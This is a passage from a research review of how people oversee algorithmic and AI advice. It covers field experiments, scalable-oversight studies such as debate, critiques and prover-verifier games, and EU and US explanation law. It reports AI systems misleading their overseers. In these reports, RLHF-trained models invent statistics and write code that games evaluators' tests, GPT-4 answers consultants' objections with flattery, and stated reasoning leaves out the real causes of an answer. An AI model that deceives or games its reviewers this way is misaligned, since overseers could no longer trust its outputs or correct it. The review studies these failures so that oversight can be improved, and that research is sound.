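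Before either price took effect, the company could use its own forecasts to compare the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, tested blocking only the managers' prices that the forecasts ranked as relatively poor. Blocking them raised profits on average, with larger gains for worse-ranked prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and the managers' full range of decisions. Blocking all of the managers' prices reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The effect on profits again varied with how the forecasts ranked the prices. Highly ranked prices increased profits. Blocking poorly ranked ones seemed to help, as before, but this time the effect was not significant.

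Both results make sense given how managers worked. They followed fashion closely and could spot trends before they appeared in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differed, while the algorithm could set a different one for each.

Huelden and colleagues suggest keeping the overrides that are forecast to help and blocking the rest. This may suit a retailer, which finds out within weeks whether a price worked. It is riskier where the reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes, because a forecast with the same blind spots as the system could block her corrections.

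Child-welfare screening provides a more direct test of whether reviewers notice errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and an algorithm gives them a risk score. A technical fault made the system show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

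This comes close to measuring the workers' discernment, which they showed even though the scores came without reasons. They also had the caller's account, which gave them a basis for doubt. However, the study counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from what the algorithm would have produced with correct inputs, and a correct score can still misjudge a family. The study therefore shows that workers resisted the faulty scores, but it doesn't establish that more children were safe as a result.

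Other overrides come from a predictable mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who ordered less than an automated system proposed after a product had sold out. The study attributes this to "censorship bias". Recorded sales stop when the shelf is empty, so they understate demand. Staff who treat those sales as the full demand order too little, and the product may sell out again. Someone who saw only the overrides could easily mistake them for stubbornness towards the system.

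Human discretion can also produce better results than an algorithm's plan. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Some analysts got their lists of cases from managers and others from an algorithm. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The researchers also randomly added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The suggestions did not appear to backfire on average, but employers routinely set deadlines, so the dates may not have threatened any freedom that analysts thought they had.

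### Language-model advice at work

The closest workplace equivalent to the laboratory experiments on written explanations took place at MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 real applications to the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners decided whether each application was good enough for the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a GPT-4 recommendation alone, and a GPT-4 recommendation with a written rationale.

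Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application when they used AI. When the AI's recommendation came with a rationale, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, which called for an opinion. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way.

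Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection overrode it more often, especially when they could read its reasons. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but they acknowledge that the disagreement may have come first, because someone who already disagrees has more reason to look for support.

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It reports that AI recommendations led to better screening than no AI, with or without written rationales. The rationales made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the quality of screening over the recommendations alone.

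*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a less favourable analysis, in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. When given rationales, screeners were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that people relied on the rationales instead of doing their own checking, and so made fewer "productive overrides", in which someone correctly refuses bad advice.

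The two accounts disagree on whether explained advice is better than no AI. Both report that giving reasons increased agreement with the AI without improving the quality of decisions, and this finding matters more for a justification requirement. A panel judged quality, so a rejected application that the panel liked may still have been a poor choice. GPT-4 is also an old model, though written explanations from the much newer GPT-5.1 did not clearly improve discernment in the car experiment.

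Screeners at MIT Solve read a fixed rationale, but many professionals can now question the model. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, the model typically produced more statistics to support its first answer. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same.

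The consultants questioned the model in a way similar to the radiologists questioning their tool. But a radiologist can go back to the scan, while a consultant who asks the model to defend an answer gets another justification from the same source. Kate Kellogg, who also worked on the Tapestry study, and her colleagues therefore recommend checking answers outside the chat.

Walsh writes more about the model's tactics than about their effect, and doesn't report how many consultants gave in or how many of them would have reached a better answer some other way. Newer models may also respond differently. GPT-5.5 tended to accommodate people's views in the donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, although a chat about charity is very different from an audit of a business case. A model that gives way whenever a reviewer objects would help her no more than one that never does, because neither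 model's reply depends on whether she is right.

### Visible reasoning at work and in the laboratory

At first sight the workplaces contradict each other on whether seeing the reasoning makes people accept more advice.

| Workplace | What people could see | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Tapestry | A simple rule or an opaque model | Lower for the simple rule |
| Radiology | Results without reasons | Two of three departments did not use them |
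| MIT Solve | A recommendation with or without a written rationale | Higher with a rationale on matters of opinion, no clear change on matters of fact |

Much of the conflict may come from using the word "reasoning" for different things. Tapestry's allocators could see the rule itself, including everything it left out. The screeners at MIT Solve saw an argument GPT-4 had written for its own recommendation, and such an argument need not mention what is missing. People can find faults, real or imagined, more easily in a mechanism than in a fluent case for its output. The laboratory results divide in roughly the same way, with written reasoning swaying tutors and coloured words exposing a crude tool's mistakes.

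This is only a plausible account, because the three workplaces also differed in their tasks, their staff and the quality of the advice. A company could test it. If it is right, Tapestry's allocators would have overruled the simple rule less had the company hidden the rule and given them a persuasive paragraph in support of each figure.

Field and laboratory results match most clearly on written rationales, which made people more likely to agree with AI recommendations but did not reliably improve their decisions. The field evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects professionals from being swayed. Logg, Minson and Moore found that national security professionals largely ignored advice, but experts at MIT Solve were as easily swayed by a rationale as volunteers were. People who are confident in their own field may resist a bare number more than a recommendation that comes with an argument.

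The child-welfare call workers are the most encouraging exception to the low discernment generally found in laboratory experiments. In the car experiment, participants saw the same listing as the AI, so those who doubted its verdict had little else to go on. The call workers had heard from someone who knew the family. Experiments that give participants only the information the AI has may therefore underestimate how well reviewers with their own sources can judge its advice, and overestimate how much those reviewers need it explained.

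## Experiments in which AI systems justify answers to human judges

Unlike the child-welfare call workers, many people who review AI work have no second source of information. A manager may ask an AI system for a program she couldn't write or a summary of documents she has no time to read, and the system's own account of its answer is then much of the evidence she has for judging it. Researchers call the search for ways to judge such work scalable oversight. The worry behind it, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it, is that human feedback may become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that as solutions grow longer and more complex, checking them eventually takes more effort than a person can manage, even with search engines and AI assistants.

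In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a less knowledgeable judge questions it and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position. A reviewer under a justification requirement is too, so experiments on consultancy are the closest thing to a direct test of such a requirement.

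### Training on the judge's approval

A developer can train a sepsis model on records of which patients had sepsis, without asking nurses whether they find its alerts convincing. Developers usually also train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters approve a wrong answer because the argument for it is convincing, training reinforces that kind of argument.

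Training on approval can make a convincing explanation weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, convincing explanations accompanied 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2. If training raises those rates to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the judge learns almost nothing from a convincing explanation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The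 evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgments, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

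The models hardly improved. Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6, 9 and 14 percentage points in the three cases, less than their acceptance of wrong outputs did. Their acceptance of right outputs must therefore have risen less than their acceptance of wrong ones, or fallen, so discernment almost certainly dropped. The size of the drop is uncertain because the figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

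The judges made an effort, using the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the reward rather than from training itself.

The trained models had learned to make errors that evaluators' checks missed. One invented statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. In the programming task, a trained model's faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but was easier to read and often failed the evaluator's first test.

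The language models were small ones from 2023, so the results don't establish how large the effect is in current systems. The reward for programs was also a proxy for human approval, though it correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as strongly (0.59) as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63). Later work supports the mechanism more than the reported numbers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating to more than 80% but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. It measured these features of the text rather than judges' mistakes. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a theoretical account of Wen's result but doesn't repeat the experiment.

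### Critiques written by a model

If arguments in favour of an answer mislead judges, a model could look for flaws instead. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique answers and showed the critiques to people hired to evaluate those answers. With the critiques, evaluators found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, although the largest increase was in minor flaws. Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used.

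They also gave the answers lower ratings. That is appropriate for bad answers, but a reviewer who reads a list of faults before every decision may also reject more good work. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't show whether reviewers got better at telling good answers from bad ones. The result does suggest that a critic takes little of the reviewer's time, unlike most of the displays in earlier experiments.

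Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For every question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that most of the answers were right (75% were). Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

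The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A small group of ten people who saw no AI answer also scored 73%. Specialists judged only about 40% of the listed points likely to guide a non-expert well. More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who checks a few of them may be reassured.

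Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, and with scores this varied, ten people are much too few to show that people do better without the AI. But the high scores raise the possibility that seeing an answer first pulls good researchers towards the average.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports the more hopeful result that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs. People over-relied on the assistant when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the earlier case for showing source evidence, but fits poorly with the idea that a reviewer also needs the system's argument. Neither experiment had a model argue against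 the answer, so the recent evidence on opposing arguments comes from debates.

### One advocate or two

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, assuming that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. An opponent can also mention what a lone advocate would leave out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo could read the story, but the 21 human judges could not. Each copy defended one of two answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. In comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, with the same total number of words as a debate. The researchers assigned it the wrong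 answer half the time.

Two later experiments studied judges who already had an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. In one debate, one copy of the model cited Concorde and argued that an American ban in the 1970s had held back a working market for supersonic flight, while the other argued that the United States had merely funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

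The table gives the share of correct judgments. Where the first column has two figures, the first is the starting score of the people who later heard one side, and the second is the starting score of those who later read a debate.

| Judges | Before or without AI | After one side | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: readers without the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman: mainstream views | 63%, 64% | 56% | 71% |
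| Rahman: sceptical views | 59%, 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Carro: non-experts | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate in every experiment, though the difference among Rahman's sceptical judges could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). When right and wrong answers get an advocate equally often, discernment is twice the accuracy minus 100%. In Khan's experiment, it was 56 points with one advocate and 76 with two. In Carro's, it was slightly below zero with one advocate, so people were no more likely to end up agreeing with a truthful advocate than with a false one. With two advocates, it was about 15 points.

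Of the 80 people who questioned a lone advocate in Carro's experiment, 18 switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched from wrong to right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 92 who read a debate, 4 gave up a right answer and 19 gave up a wrong one, and average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

These results need a little caution because the debate group happened to start at 41%, worse than chance, which left it more room to improve. The final scores, 58% after debate and 49% after a lone advocate, are also too close to distinguish reliably with groups of this size. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 points in favour of the lone advocate to 24 in favour of debate. The evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than it made wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left people more accurate than a lone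 advocate would have. People who began with a false general belief about the topic were still right only 44% of the time after the debate.

### How an opponent helps

Khan and colleagues reviewed every case in which a judge chose wrongly. With one advocate, the most common cause, present in 74% of the errors, was that the judge never got the advocate to reveal the key evidence against its own answer. The judge went along with the advocate without any plausible evidence in only 14%. In debates, the most common cause was that the truthful model had picked poor quotations (67%). An opponent who has read the story can present evidence that a judge who hasn't read it wouldn't know to ask for, which may be why letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

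The quotations seem to matter more than the rhetoric. In a side experiment with AI models as judges, the judges' accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was much higher when the debaters could only quote than when they could do both, because arguing gave the debater on the wrong side more ways to mislead. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story to suit its answer, and they expect useful debates to depend on evidence the judge can trust.

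Carro's judges had no verified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up, which plausibly explains part of why they scored lower, though the questions and the judges also differed. A reviewer who reads a debate about a legal contract with the clauses in front of her is closer to Khan's judges, while one who reads a debate about an economic forecast may be closer to Carro's.

In Khan's experiments with AI judges, the researchers made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. Judges became more accurate when the models debating each other were more persuasive, but less accurate when a more persuasive model argued unopposed for one answer. If people respond the same way, requiring models to justify their answers would work less well as models get better at arguing, even if nobody trains them to mislead.

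Debate also has weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, with a planned 400 human participants, on whether judges favour the side that uses jargon, writes more, sets an anchor or includes a fallacy. Khan's strict word limits removed the advantage of length. A company that used debates would need similar limits or risk rewarding the longer speech.

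Adding more judges may help. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them into threes after the fact, and used each group's majority answer. These majority answers were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Some judges also discussed the case with each other after reading the debate. Their confidence went up, but their individual accuracy barely changed (63% before the discussion, 62% after). This is modest evidence that an organisation with three available reviewers should have them vote separately, without discussing the case first.

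### When the system is usually right

In all the comparisons in the table, the lone advocate was assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would score 50%. A deployed system normally defends the answer it thinks is right, and is right much more often than that. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy, the setup with a lone advocate, when weaker AI models did the judging, but they called consultancy a weak baseline because the advocate is wrong so often. When they let the models choose which answer to defend, the judge's verdicts were less likely to reinforce wrong answers after a debate than after a one-sided case.

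Deferring to a model can be more accurate than judging a debate. In Khan's experiment, GPT-4-Turbo answered about 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had access to the story. A human judge who simply accepted its honest answers would therefore have done slightly better than the 88% that people achieved with debates. This comparison assumes that the model answers honestly, and oversight is needed largely because nobody can take that for granted.

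Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues is the most relevant here because its 192 participants knew that the AI was usually right. Each participant answered four questions, and the model's answer was correct on exactly three. Everyone could chat with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Participants who read the arguments were 73% accurate, and those who did not were 69% accurate. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the model's 75%.

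People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001). The researchers had also planned a separate test of whether the two arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.48). Reading both sides clearly made people more sceptical, but it is uncertain whether it made them more selective about when to follow the model, since only one question in four could reveal this.

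In 72 conversations, people got the right answer even though the model had earlier got the question wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The models in this experiment are now very old, and if a newer one defended its mistakes consistently, people would have fewer contradictions to notice.

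Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight scheme than with a modern model that argued for its own preferred answer. Carro's experiment was not such a test, because the researchers again told the advocate which side to take. An opposing case restores some of judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when the lone advocate is as likely to be wrong as right, but no experiment with human judges has yet shown this for a system that is right nine times in ten.

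A good record may also make judges less careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models became more persuasive after being helpful in earlier rounds, but human advisers did not. Telling the truth gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave the models. A reviewer who reasonably listens more to an adviser who has been right will find the rare error harder to spot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of several oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every scheme did worse as the system under review grew stronger.

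### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer could also train a model to write solutions that people can check more easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this in repeated rounds. In each round, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model is then rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier trains on these new attempts in the next round.

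The researchers then gave solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. The first result is encouraging because the model had learned to satisfy a small program, and the benefit carried over to humans. The second result shows that solutions written to pass a check also got past people, which repeats Wen's finding, though here the researchers produced the effect on purpose.

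The method helps only if the developer knows that the deployed model learned the helpful role, and a reviewer can't tell this from the solution alone. One clear advantage over training on approval is that the helpful model gets no reward for a convincing mistake. But the method requires correct answers to train on, and many of the tasks where oversight matters most have none.

Writing for a checker can also reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second one to translate its solution into a checkable form, but it leaves human evaluation to future work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that some researchers define legibility by whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, and others by whether a person can follow the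 text. A text can be easy to follow and still skip the step that matters. Kirchner's experiment therefore remains the main evidence that training models to write for a checker helps people.

Debate can also be used to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, this training improved mathematical reasoning and reduced the gaming of rewards in 2026 experiments, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The judges in that work were AI models, whose reactions are a poor guide to people's. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, debates helped human judges but did not help most of the AI judges.

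### Reasons that leave out the cause

Even a correct and readable justification may not describe how the system reached its answer. This can also be true of the chain of reasoning that many current models write out before they reply. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models built to reason at length give more faithful accounts than others, but not entirely faithful ones. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that stated reasons may omit the factors that drove an answer or rationalise a decision shaped by bias. *Position* (2026) likewise warns against treating such reasoning as a reliable monitoring tool.

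Whether a reviewer needs to know how a model reached its answer depends on what she has to decide. If she only needs to know whether a proof is valid, she can check the steps, however the model found them. If she needs to know whether a system refused a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity, a sound financial argument for the refusal doesn't settle it, because the system might have refused for another reason and composed the argument afterwards. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful yet were hard to monitor because they left out key factors, and this varied sharply between model families.

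Debate is only a partial remedy. An opponent can point out a bad argument or missing evidence, but if it is another copy of the same model, it may have no better access than the judge to what caused the first copy's answer.

### Judges who might resent the argument

The experiments by Khan, Wen, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues recorded accuracy and confidence, and in some cases time, but none reports a measure of reactance or felt autonomy. The closest measure is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people rated language-model advisers as more likeable, persuasive and reliable than human ones. These ratings are weak evidence that the judges felt no pressure, because people can like an adviser and still feel pressured by it.

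Carro's lone advocates openly tried to persuade judges, which should provoke reactance if anything in these experiments does. A backfire would be a case where a judge began with the advocate's answer and then abandoned it. The published figures classify changes of mind by whether judges moved towards the truth, not towards the advocate's answer, so they don't separate backfires from ordinary persuasion. The researchers have released their data, so someone could count the backfires.

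## Laws that require explanations and human oversight

The judges in the debate experiments read arguments to decide whether an answer was right, but laws on explaining algorithms often require explanations for the person a decision affects. A bank that uses AI to assess loans may owe an explanation to an applicant it turns down. It may also have to ensure that the loan officer who oversees the system can understand its output. These duties are separate because the officer has to decide whether to accept the output before the bank refuses the loan, while the applicant wants to know afterwards whether she can challenge the refusal.

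Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas argue in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) that people who review an AI system's outputs need different explanations from people who contest its decisions. They wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), whose members are regulators, companies and universities. They point out that a reviewer usually has little time and needs a short explanation, whereas someone contesting a decision can study the details. An explanation written for one may therefore be of little use to the other.

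### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exemption is based on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

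The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that a reviewer who lacked the training or authority to depart from the software's proposal did not count as human involvement. But on a common view, Article 22 stopped applying once a human examined each case, even if she followed the software out of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily.

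The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

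The Court's main ruling on what an explanation must contain, C-203/22, arose after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she could hardly have learned from the score alone why she was refused.

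In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

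The Court's suggestion would be a counterfactual explanation. In Haag's meta-analysis, counterfactuals had no average effect on the accuracy of people using AI advice, but this is weak evidence against the suggestion. Participants in those experiments generally judged cases they knew only from a screen, whereas CK knew her own finances and could recognise a wrong entry. The duty does, however, assume that people can follow a plain account of the procedure and know enough about themselves to find the mistake in it.

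A company can't refuse to explain just because it calls its method a trade secret. As Arthur Cox notes, it must disclose the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses it. The person affected may have to rely on an official who has seen information that she hasn't.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right to an explanation of decisions that rest on certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the organisation using the system (the "deployer") to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a person was also involved in the decision. However, it covers only uses listed in the Act, so a patient would have no such right over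 a sepsis alert that counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device.

Wendehorst and Dorffner think the right in Article 86 covers any use of an AI system that could materially influence the outcome, which would make it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar one and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide one.

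Learning the system's role helps the person affected mainly if she can use it in a complaint. Suppose an unsuccessful job applicant learns that software ranked her fortieth and that no manager opened her file. She might have grounds for a challenge that a list of her weaknesses would not have given her. The duty to explain the system's role relies on her knowing what that role should have been, or finding a lawyer or consumer group that knows.

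### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower and more standardised. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The rule applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, and failing to reach the lender's qualifying score does not count as an adequate reason.

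According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons for an adverse credit decision is unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must give the actual reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. This requirement is harder to meet than it may seem when a lender uses a language model, because the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

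The notice doesn't describe the lender's system. It is based on the assumption that a few short phrases are enough for someone to correct an error in her record or improve her chances next time. That is plausible for "income insufficient", though she doesn't learn how much income would have been enough. She would learn more under the Court of Justice's suggestion about different personal data.

### Equipping the person who oversees the system

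Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the people who use and oversee high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of Article 13, which requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy. They must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

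This assumes that the person handling the case has received the general information and can apply it. A nurse who read last year that a sepsis model performs poorly on dialysis patients has to remember this when an alert appears for one.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system. It also names automation bias as something overseers must "remain aware" of. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

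A provider could probably comply with both articles without giving a reason for every output, so neither is a justification requirement. Maxwell and Dumas regretted a similar omission in the 2021 draft, which required an explanation of the system as a whole but not of individual outputs. They considered explanations of individual outputs essential for effective oversight, although CERRE's report also warns that explanations can make people complacent. In later experiments with tutors and with screeners at MIT Solve, written reasons mostly increased agreement, which makes the omission look less serious.

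EU law comes closest to requiring justification in two rulings by the Court of Justice, from 2020 and 2022, on algorithms that look for signs of terrorism. According to CERRE's report, the rulings require that people who receive an alert be able to understand the reasons for it, so that they can detect false alarms and discrimination. The Court also excluded opaque machine learning from some of these uses. The Court assumed that an analyst who sees the reasons for a false alarm will recognise it as false, but experiments on explanations have seldom found this. Still, an analyst who can look up a passenger's other records has a better chance of spotting an error than someone judging a used car from a listing.

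Article 14 rests on a similar assumption, that people who know about automation bias will resist it. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues knew that some of GPT-4's answers were wrong, yet they still grew more confident in the wrong ones. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, though reviewers who reject good advice because they resent it are a problem too.

The power to override may do more, at least for reviewers who have information the system lacks. Whether they can use it depends partly on their employer. Beebe, the oncology nurse, could have had software with a working override button and still needed a physician's approval to press it. Article 26 of the Act therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

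For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks make sense given the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, where majority votes helped but discussion did not. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

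### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses on the Act's list from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists delays in writing the technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

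| Duty | Owed to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Person affected | Applies |
| US reasons for refusing credit | Applicant | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but effect doubtful |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Deployer and overseer | Starts on 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
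| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Deployer and overseer | Starts on 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 |

It is harder to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but it did not change the start date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given before the amendment in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's Sozialministerium. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give December 2027 for "obligations regarding high-risk systems" on the list, but do not mention Article 86.

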